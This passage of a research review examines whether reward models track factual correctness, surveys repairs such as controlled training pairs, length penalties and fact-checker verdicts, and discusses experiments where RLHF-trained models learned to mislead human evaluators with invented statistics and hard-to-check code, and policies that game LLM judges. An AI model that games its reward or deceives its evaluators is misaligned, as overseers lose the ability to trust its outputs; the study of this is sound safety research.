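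The researchers removed the question, swapped it for a different one, or changed its numbers. In other tests, they cut the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They did not make any steps false. For each change, they measured how far the score moved in either direction.

Removing the question generally changed the reward models' scores least. Changing the numbers in the question affected the scores much more, especially on grade-school problems. Of the cuts, removing all the working and leaving only the answer had the largest effect, so the models seem to have relied on the written steps instead of solving the problems themselves.

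The next table shows how these changes affected the accuracy of best-of-N selection, averaged over four sets of maths problems. In the first column, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and in the second, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight. Each column uses a different reward model.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen solutions | Llama solutions |
|---|---|---|
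| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Question, first half of solution missing | 66.4% | 32.2% |
| Question, second half of solution missing | 65.5% | 32.6% |
| Full solution with a different question | 64.5% | 24.0% |
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |

The experiments support only a weaker version of Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent and don't really understand the problem. A maths solution usually restates the problem as it goes along, so a careful human grader could also find many mistakes without seeing the question. And with the Llama solutions, removing the question reduced the gain from selection from ten points to seven.

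The results with swapped questions are even weaker evidence against these reward models. A correct solution to one problem is a wrong answer to another, so when the question doesn't match, all of the candidates are wrong. Even a perfect grader would then choose no better than randomly, which is roughly what the reward models did. Changing the numbers in a question also usually makes a correct solution wrong, so a score that tracks correctness should change a lot.

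ProcessBench provides better evidence of weakness. In this test, a model must find the first mistake in a solution or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. In results that Nikulkov collects, the larger of the two Skywork reward models that Xu and colleagues tested scored 70.8 on grade-school problems but 21.0 on the hardest competition problems. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on labels for each step scored 87.3 and 71.1 on the same two sets. Some reward models therefore do have the limits that Xu and colleagues describe, but training on individual steps can greatly reduce them.

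### Scores after each token

A reward model can produce a score after every token (a word or piece of a word), but standard training uses only the score after the last one. The earlier scores are mostly noise. Nikulkov compared pairs of answers using the scores that standard reward models gave halfway through each answer, and the preferred answer scored higher only 48% to 60% of the time.

Nikulkov's method makes these intermediate scores meaningful by adding two penalties during training. One grows with the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other with the squared difference between neighbouring scores. The prediction that minimises a squared error is an average, so the score after k tokens should approach the average final score of answers that begin that way:

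score after k tokens ≈ E[final score | question, first k tokens]

With this training, the halfway accuracy of the largest model, built on Qwen3-32B, rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, and its accuracy on complete answers hardly changed.

Nikulkov then plotted this model's scores for five answers to a question asking for the capital of Italy. "Rome" alone received the highest final score. In "It is Rome", the score fell during "It is" and rose sharply at "Rome". Adding "also known as The City of Love", a nickname usually given to Paris, after "Rome" lowered the final score. Adding the true "also known as The Eternal City" also lowered the score at first, but the score then partly recovered.

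This example shows that one reward model's score can respond to particular words in a way that fits the facts. The true addition is a useful control because it suggests that part of the score's drop after the false addition came from adding any text at all. But one example can't show how often the score behaves this way, and Nikulkov chose a fact that appears many times in every language model's training data.

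The example also leaves open whether the model reacted to falsity or unfamiliarity. "The Eternal City" often follows "Rome", and "The City of Love" seldom does, so a model that penalized unusual phrases would produce the same pattern. Testing a popular misconception would help separate the two explanations. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is a familiar but wrong answer, and a model that tracks correctness should still score it lower than the right one.

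The same limit applies to Nikulkov's other illustrations, which use errors that a reward model could easily recognise. In one, the answer lists the Fibonacci numbers but has 10 in place of 8, and the score drops at the wrong number and partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow. In another, a solution goes from 2y = 2 to y = 2, and the score falls at that step. These examples help locate what the reward model reacted to. However, training a 32-billion-parameter model to give readable intermediate scores did not make it much better at judging facts. It scored 73.7% on RewardBench 2's factuality test, against 72.6% for the standard version.

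### Training on truth labels

Human preferences may mix truth with other qualities, so one alternative is to train a reward model only on what is true. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using pairs of true and false statements from four datasets: questions that invite common misconceptions, claims based on Wikipedia, school science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained the reward models from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

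The researchers then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one says that subsidies for it distort the market. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap usually grew with model size. The direction varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on labour unions and renewable energy, and right-leaning ones on taxation and the death penalty.

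Political content in the training data is unlikely to explain why the reward models score right-leaning statements lower. Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2% of the misconception dataset and under 1% of the others, and they removed it before training. They also considered whether style could be the cause. If words such as "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements, a reward model could learn to score both lower without any political content in its training data.

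To check this, they trained a much simpler model on each dataset. It counts sequences of one to three words, so it can pick up habits of wording but not facts about the world. On the facts and falsehoods written by language models, its scores leaned the same way as the reward models' scores, so style may well explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relationship to the reward models' scores.

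Simple differences in wording are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, but the simple model could not detect longer patterns, such as how a sentence builds an argument. The political preferences may also have come from Pythia's pretraining, just as the different values of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models came from the pretraining of their base models. Fulay and colleagues did not train comparison models on pairs unrelated to truth, so it is hard to tell whether the truth labels contributed to the effect.

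Most of the political statements are value judgments, so a reward model makes no factual error by scoring one above another. But the results show that accurate labels are not enough to produce a score that depends only on truth. The labels identify only which training statements are true, and the model has to generalise from those to a very different kind of statement.

Another approach builds the score from information about truth inside a language model. Macijauskas (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The hope is that these activations encode whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. Some probes were trained on labelled answers, while others used methods that need no labels, such as contrast-consistent search, which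 looks for a pattern in the activations that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

In the dissertation, Macijauskas attached the probes to a pretrained language model and used their output as a reward to train other language models. Experiments with GPT-2 XL failed, but later training made the chat model Vicuna more accurate on the target dataset without harming its performance on general language tasks. Despite its title, the dissertation does not examine the knowledge of existing reward models.

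A language model's activations can supply a useful training signal about correctness without new human preference data. However, Macijauskas defines "truthfulness" narrowly, as accuracy on selected datasets of two-choice questions. A probe that works on these questions might still miss a single false claim in a long answer, the kind of error reward models most often have to catch.

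## Do repairs make reward models follow the truth?

Some repairs make a reward model's score depend more on correctness, but the factual accuracy of the language model used in the repair limits the improvement. Repairs that only suppress a surface feature can pass a benchmark and still fail when a policy is trained on the repaired score, because the policy may shift towards a different feature or become less accurate.

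A repair can also show whether a reward model already had information about correctness. If the model ranks answers by correctness once a surface feature no longer affects the score, the feature must have been masking that information. If the model lacks the information, a repair has to add it. By removing a direction from the activations, Fein and colleagues found that hedging had masked such information, but they did not find this for agreement with the user.

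### Training on controlled pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, in effect turned the truth test and the style test into training data. Their method, Crome, adds new pairs to an ordinary preference dataset in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that should decide how good an answer to the question is, such as accuracy and relevance.
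2. It rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the label is a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

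A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the pairs from the second step could still teach a preference for length. The ties work against this, because under an unrelated question the longer version earns nothing. If d is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart.

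Developers don't have to list the surface features in advance, which is useful because they rarely know them all. Srivastava and colleagues make idealised assumptions, including a rewriter that changes exactly one quality at a time, and prove that the error in the learned weights then grows only with the logarithm of the number of surface features.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers written for other prompts and labels them as losers.

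| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety questions, which have little to do with factual accuracy. On the hard chat questions, Crome beat ordinary training but not RRM.

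The researchers also tested changes that should not affect a ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text or code comments. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly did best on 21 of 23 kinds of change. It was more accurate than RRM overall, but its accuracy was 19.8% lower on the altered text than on the original benchmark, a drop almost as large as RRM's 21.5%.

The ties helped, since every version trained with some kind of tie beat a version trained only on differences in quality. One alternative was to paraphrase an answer and label the original and the paraphrase a tie, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Switching the question avoids that risk because it leaves both answers unchanged.

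In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 also judged Crome's choice better 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice better 21.9% of the time. Style affects GPT-4's judgments too, so this is weaker evidence than an answer key would be.

These results show that training on controlled pairs can change what a reward model's score depends on. They are weaker evidence that the score tracks truth, because none of the tests isolates factual errors while holding style fixed. The pairs also rely on Gemini's judgments of which rewrites are more accurate, so they can't train the reward model to catch a misconception that Gemini labels as correct. And the deliberately worsened answers contain induced errors, which Malik and colleagues found easier for reward models to catch than natural ones.

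### When suppressing one feature strengthens another

An easier repair leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts points from its score for the unwanted feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this with length by training a small Llama model against a recent Skywork reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting.

As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. But on TriviaQA, where the model must write the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, and its stated confidence predicted less well which answers were right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

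The researchers call it reward bias substitution when a repair aimed at one feature shifts training pressure onto a correlated feature. A length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and reward models already favour answers without hedges.

It is less clear that the rise in confidence explains the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and shorter answers may leave less room for reasoning. The penalty was also a fixed amount rather than an estimate of this reward model's bias towards length, so it may have overcorrected.

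A simplified version of a model in the paper's appendix shows how substitution can happen. Suppose a score has a weight of 1 on length, 1 on assertiveness and 2 on correctness, all measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's answers. (Correctness is a matter of degree here.) If the features are normally distributed and training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^score, the average of each feature moves by

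its own weight + the sum, over the other features, of (correlation × weight)

Now suppose the starting policy's longer answers are usually more hedged (length and assertiveness correlate at −0.5) and more accurate (length and correctness correlate at +0.3). The repair sets the weight on length to zero.

| Trained on | Change in length | Change in assertiveness | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
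| Original score | +1.1 | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| Score without length | +0.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

The weight on assertiveness is the same in both rows. Training on the repaired score produces more assertive answers because the repair removed the reward for length, which had favoured hedged ones. Correctness falls because longer answers tended to be more accurate.

The repair's effect depends on the correlations. The next table compares training on the repaired score with training on the original, using correlations that are either zero or the same size as before. The last column gives the researchers' names for the outcomes.

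| Longer answers from the starting policy are | Assertiveness | Correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, equally assertive | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| Less accurate, more hedged | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| More accurate, more hedged | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| More accurate, equally assertive | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |
| Equally accurate, equally assertive | 0 | 0 | Silent non-op |

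Substitution also covers cases where another surface feature shifts but correctness stays the same. Audit-distribution sensitivity means that the outcome depends on which dataset the developer used to estimate the bias.

A developer would normally check the repair on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers written mostly by other models. The repaired score gives no weight to length on the benchmark in any of the five cases, so the repair always appears to work. But the outcome depends on correlations in the answers of the policy being trained, and the benchmark doesn't contain those answers.

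The researchers prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which the same repair leads to the first four outcomes in the table, although every statistic on the benchmark data is identical, including those that use the true quality of each answer. They also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and the other surface features in the answers of policies trained with and without the repair. This check is practical where an answer key exists, but reward models are most useful where there isn't one. It also covers only the features the developer thought to measure.

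Researchers retested two published repairs on five reward models with best-of-N selection and got mixed results. The first repair estimates the effect of length on the score and subtracts it. On a set of general prompts, this cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models ended up scoring longer answers lower. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than before the repair. On school maths problems, the same repair left all five models favouring longer answers, and for one model it lowered the accuracy of the selected answers by 3.6 points. The second repair, which removes activation directions, still improved results for four of the five models.

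The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve measured a real improvement in a policy's answers but did not report what happened to the other features. None measured the policy's confidence.

Some repairs achieve little even on a benchmark. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduced the correlation between length and score on RM-Bench from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest correlation among the methods it compared. RM-Bench has correct and incorrect answers in every style, so a score that followed correctness should correlate much less with length.

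It can also be hard to find the right strength for a repair. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a length bias as "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against". When the researchers used a debiased score directly as the reward on competition maths, the policy's answers became longer or shorter depending on how much of the bias they removed. Accuracy eventually fell at both extremes, and no setting in between produced a large, lasting gain.

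### Adding a fact-checker's verdict

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, added new information to the score instead of taking a feature away. They started with ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and built a checker from a general language model. To save effort, the checker examines only the points on which two answers disagree:

1. It identifies the factual claims on which the answers differ.
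2. It writes questions that would settle those differences.
3. It gathers evidence, either from a web search or from the language model's own knowledge.
4. It gives each answer a 0 or a 1 for accuracy, and the system adds this to ArmoRM's score.

A separate component decides whether a prompt needs fact-checking. Another checker writes short programs to test whether an answer followed instructions such as those about length or format.

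The first two columns show accuracy on RM-Bench's general questions, and the third shows accuracy on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, another test of choosing between a right and a wrong answer.

| Evaluator | Styles match | Wrong answer more elaborate | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7% | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 60.5% | 15.0% | 51.9% |
| Both, with the checking procedure | 86.0% | 60.2% | 68.2% |
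| The same, with web search | 84.2% | 59.7% | 60.7% |

The checker's verdict helped most where style favoured the wrong answer, raising accuracy by about 26 points, compared with 9 where the styles matched. This fits the idea that ArmoRM could already detect many of the errors but gave style too much weight. Style still mattered after the repair, probably in part because ArmoRM's score still decides between the answers when the checker gives both the same verdict.

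The fact-checking procedure itself mattered. When Peng and colleagues replaced its steps with a single request for GPT-4o mini to score each answer, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 52.9%.

Web search made the results slightly worse on RM-Bench and much worse on JudgeBench, possibly because it returned irrelevant pages. The best results therefore came from checking disputed facts against a second language model's memory, not an outside source. This can correct the reward model's errors when the second model has the facts right, but not errors that both models make.

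The researchers also used the scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on preference pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. With ArmoRM's scores, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 54.8% to 51.6%. With scores from a version of the checker built mainly on a small Llama model, it rose slightly to 55.3%, so the checker's main benefit on this test was preventing the loss of accuracy caused by ordinary preference training. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the result rose from 39.5% to 44.4% with ArmoRM and to 48.5% with the checker.

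### Rewards that count supported claims

Some developers replace the preference score with a reward based mainly on fact-checking. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejected a plain LLM judge for this purpose because even strong models struggle to assess long answers. Its reward instead splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against search results:

reward = supported claims / (1 + all claims) + a bonus for detail + a bonus for relevance

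Amatya, Setty and colleagues tested this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). They found that true but irrelevant claims can raise the reward. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then listed true facts about garden designers in general. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. A short biography with three correct claims would score 0.75 on that term, and the relevance bonus could add at most 0.1.

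About 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained such claims, but the share was about as high for the other methods that produced long answers, so the padding may not have come from this reward. The reward also barely rose during the training run, which was a tenth as long as the original.

One alternative, a baseline in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), is a yes-or-no reward that checks only whether the retrieved evidence contradicts the answer. Adding irrelevant facts doesn't raise the score, but neither does adding useful details, so a vague answer could score as well as an informative one.

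Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce each method's published results in its original setting. No method reproduced in full.

| Method | What training rewards | What held up | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Higher share of supported claims | More accurate biographies than standard training, by 2.6 points (5.6 published) | Helpfulness: it won 37.7% of comparisons with standard training (51.2% published) |
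| FactAlign | Supported answers and sentences | The released model beat its base model by 2.7 points | A retrained model got worse by 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Correct answers, then refusals | The released model's higher score on short questions | It gave fewer correct answers |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims | A 1.1-point gain in the accuracy of biographies | The published gain of 21 points |
| FAITH | Answers that fit what the model is estimated to know | Small gains on two of four datasets | Refusing when it didn't know |

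The FactAlign result is the strongest. Its released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its base model, and the gain remained with a different source of evidence. The failed retraining used a smaller model and left out part of the original data, so it is weak evidence against the method.

FLAME's gain resembles the TriviaQA result from Peng and colleagues. Standard preference training lowered the accuracy of biographies from 53.9 to 51.6, and FLAME largely avoided that loss, finishing at 54.2.

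KnowRL's higher score is misleading. The released model declined 93% of the questions, up from 10% for its base model, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500. The score rose because it excludes declined questions. The reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining earns a higher reward whenever p is below two thirds. That could be sensible for a cautious assistant, but it rewards a model for answering almost no hard questions.

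The researchers then trained the same Llama model with each of the five methods and compared the results on four tests. Only two improvements over the untrained model were significant. FactGRPO improved very slightly on biographies, and FAITH's improvement came from answering with a word or two. FactGRPO also lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA, and FAITH lost about 25. The researchers trained with each method only once and used smaller budgets than the original papers, so their results can't show that the methods would fail at full scale.

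When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, different rewards gave the highest scores to different models' answers. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. The KnowRL and FAITH rewards both scored FLAME's answers above the untrained model's, although FLAME did not beat the untrained model on any of the benchmarks. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers highest only because all the others failed its format check. If each reward measured factual accuracy well, their scores should agree much more.

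Results also depend on the evidence used for checking. Verifying the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about twenty percentage points and changed the ranking of the methods. In an audit of 300 claims, counting only those on which two human annotators agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on this checker would therefore penalise a fair number of true statements.

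Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, give a clear example of one proxy replacing another. They trained models to answer questions from supplied passages, with a reward equal to the share of sentences that the passages supported. A copied sentence is almost always supported, so a model can easily raise its reward by copying. The table shows the results for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone would support, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

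| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

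The reward rose in every case and the answers became less accurate. The penalty for copying worked as intended, but the model then refused most questions.

Pham and colleagues had more success when they changed what earned credit. A sentence counts only if the model wrote it instead of copying it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. They also compare each sentence with other sentences, so a copied one gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median change was a 38% fall in the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves and a 46% rise in the number of supported ones. A supported sentence can still be false, because the passages can be wrong.

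Of these repairs, the fact-checker's verdict most clearly makes a score depend more on correctness, because it helps most where style favours the wrong answer. Controlled pairs probably do this too, and showing raters the outcome of an action also adds information. A length penalty adds no information about truth, while counting supported claims adds some but still makes it easy to score well without answering the question. Without further safeguards, both tend to replace one proxy with another.

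## Did training on human feedback teach a model to mislead its evaluators?

In the best-known experiment on this question, training made a small model's wrong answers more convincing to people but didn't make the model more accurate. However, the experiment's main reward models couldn't reward answers for being correct, because they never saw the stories the questions were about. Later experiments show that a model can also learn to fool a scorer that has all the evidence, especially if the scorer is weak.

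### The experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would make a model better at convincing people without making it better at its task. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model read a passage from QuALITY (about 5,000 tokens on average), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The wrong answer was the one that had tempted the largest number of earlier readers. In the second, the model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

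The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models against three different scorers:

- A task-specific reward model for QuALITY, which had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments.
- A general reward model for QuALITY, which had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- A simulated rater for APPS, which gave a program full marks if it passed the two easiest tests.

The simulated rater was a fixed rule, based on a pilot study in which people checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own. Its verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

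People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

### More approval without more accuracy

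Approval is the share of outputs that people judged correct, and an "unsure" verdict counts as disapproval. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Change in approval | False positives, before | False positives, after | Human error rate, before | Human error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
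| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS, simulated rater | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, reports a drop of 1.8 points for the general reward model.

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, people were wrong 58.5% of the time when judging between two options, which is worse than chance. Approval rose by only 6 percentage points, although people accepted wrong answers 24 points more often. If about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, people must also have accepted correct answers roughly ten points less often. Training therefore seems to have made the model's arguments less useful for recognizing both correct and wrong answers.

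Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters probably don't explain these changes. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each of the others. Raters put at least as much effort into evaluating the trained model. They used the full three minutes for QuALITY answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

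The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. For a question about funding open-access journals, it made up statistics to support a wrong answer, and a rater commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the rater wrote. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

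As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than in the main experiment. This shows that the training procedure could improve accuracy when the reward was accurate. On QuALITY, however, the control reward did not depend on the argument at all, and people often found the resulting explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". We therefore can't tell from this control whether a reward that tracked the truth and also favoured good arguments would have made the remaining wrong answers more persuasive.

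### What the policy and the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work and noticed something odd when they ran the original code. Their trained models chose the same letter for about 98% of questions, regardless of the story. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. The three researchers traced this to missing information, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

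The code cut each story to its first few hundred tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o compared the cut stories with the full ones and judged that about 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had a clear answer. The reward models received no part of the story and scored the policy's output using the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument for it.

A policy in this position has little to gain from reading. If it answered the remaining 12% of questions correctly and guessed on the others, it would be right about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the original policy. So accuracy could barely rise unless the wording of the options revealed the answer. A policy could raise its reward much further by arguing better for whichever letter it picked.

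Wen and colleagues use "mislead" to describe an effect on people, and they call the behaviour unintended because nobody had prompted or trained the model to deceive. On most QuALITY questions, the model could not determine whether its answer was right. It had learned to defend guesses persuasively, which differs from hiding a known error but can do as much harm.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these restrictions. That isn't quite fair, because an appendix table lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model and omits the story. But a reader could easily miss this, and the table doesn't show that the code cut the policy's stories. The paper also presents its set-up as standard RLHF, in which a developer would try to give both models enough information to do the task.

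The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. The three researchers did not repeat this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these cuts explained most of its result. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, but its reward came from a fixed rule that imitates shallow checking. The result shows what can happen when raters run only easy tests, but not what would happen with a learned reward model.

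### Running it again with the story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model. They made several changes at once:

1. The policy and the reward model both received the full story.
2. Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2 7B, which could not take in such long inputs.
3. The policy reasoned first and then gave its answer, where the original had answered first and justified the choice afterwards.
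4. New instructions told the reward model to give wrong answers low scores, and described a check that marks which quotations match the story word for word.

This time, training raised both the reward and accuracy, which went from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

A second run kept the other changes but this time withheld the story from the policy as well as the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, whereas the policy that had the story learned to answer correctly. Comparing these runs gives the clearest estimate of the story's effect, because both used the same model and prompts.

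The second run also complicates the researchers' explanation. They attribute the original failure, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, entirely to the missing information. But accuracy did not drop when they removed the information again, so the newer model or the new prompts must have mattered too, or the original drop of about two points was partly noise. A drop in accuracy is also a poor test of whether a policy has become misleading, because the original finding was that people approved of more answers while accuracy did not change. Accuracy did not change in the second run either.

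Nobody showed the new answers to people, so we don't know how persuasive the wrong ones were. Training reduced the error rate to 28%, but it may also have made the remaining errors harder to spot. The re-run has no equivalent of the false positive rate, the most striking number in the original study.

The re-run also covers only one of the three original settings. The task-specific reward model was also trained without any stories, so it probably had the same weakness, but nobody has tested a corrected version. The researchers did not test the changes one by one, partly because each run took about three days on eight large graphics processors. The check on quotations could be important, because inventing evidence was one of the original policy's main tactics.

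### Did the missing story imitate a hurried rater?

Wen and colleagues replied that they intentionally withheld the article from the reward model to imitate supervision by a person who has too little time to check every answer against a long text. They added that popular training software often truncates inputs, and that using a flawed reward is not the same as deliberately training a model to deceive.

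The reply is right that the human judges were hurried. They had three minutes, while a passage of 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Before the model was trained on human feedback, they judged correctly only about 58% of the time, even with the passage in front of them.

Unlike a rater who has no story, one who has too little time can still search it for a quotation or skim the relevant scene, and would sometimes catch an invention. The verdicts that trained the task-specific reward model came from an earlier study of debate, which set no time limit but did not give raters the entire story. Chandna and colleagues point out that these raters had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The reward model had neither the story nor the tool.

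The table brings the conditions together.

| Condition | Policy saw | Scorer saw | Human judge saw | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, original | Opening of the story | Answer and argument, no story | Whole story, for 3 minutes | Barely changed |
| QuALITY, control trained on truth | Probably the same opening | Answer key | Whole story, for 3 minutes | Rose |
| APPS, original | Problem, cut short in about a third of cases | Results of the two easiest tests | Problem, program and own tests, for 10 minutes | Barely changed |
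| QuALITY re-run, with story | Whole story | Whole story, answer and argument | No human test | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| QuALITY re-run, story withheld | Opening of the story | Answer and argument, no story | No human test | Stayed near chance |

A reward model that never receives the story can't track the truth about it, however good its training, unless the options or the argument give the answer away. In the truth test, changing which answer the story supports would leave the model's inputs the same, so its score could not change. Its failure is therefore little evidence about reward models that are given the story. The failure fits the theory about raters who see only part of what happened, but it doesn't show that preference training makes a reward model's scores insensitive to facts in its input.

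The human result still stands, but it matters for a different reason. The policy learned to persuade a scorer that had no access to the story, and its arguments then persuaded people who had the story open. This suggests that persuasive habits learned from a badly informed scorer can carry over to better-informed judges, at least when those judges have only three minutes.

### Scorers that see the whole problem

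School maths offers a cleaner test because the problem statement contains everything needed to find the answer. Three studies from 2026 trained policies against LLM judges that graded maths solutions without an answer key. These judges were not reward models, and none of the studies tested people.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write answers, judge them, and train on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed.

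The judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, yet it accepted 72% of wrong answers even when the prompt told it to recompute the solution. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2% of them. A scorer can therefore have the evidence and skill to catch an error and still base its verdict on how plausible the answer looks.

Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the policy from reasoning before it answered. Low accuracy left room for a large gap between acceptance and accuracy, because that gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the policy could reason, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. The result is most worrying for tasks near the limit of a policy's ability.

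The strength of the judge also matters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen policies against judges of different sizes and families. These are some of the results for the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters, on problems it had not trained on:

| Judge | Accepted, before | Accepted, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
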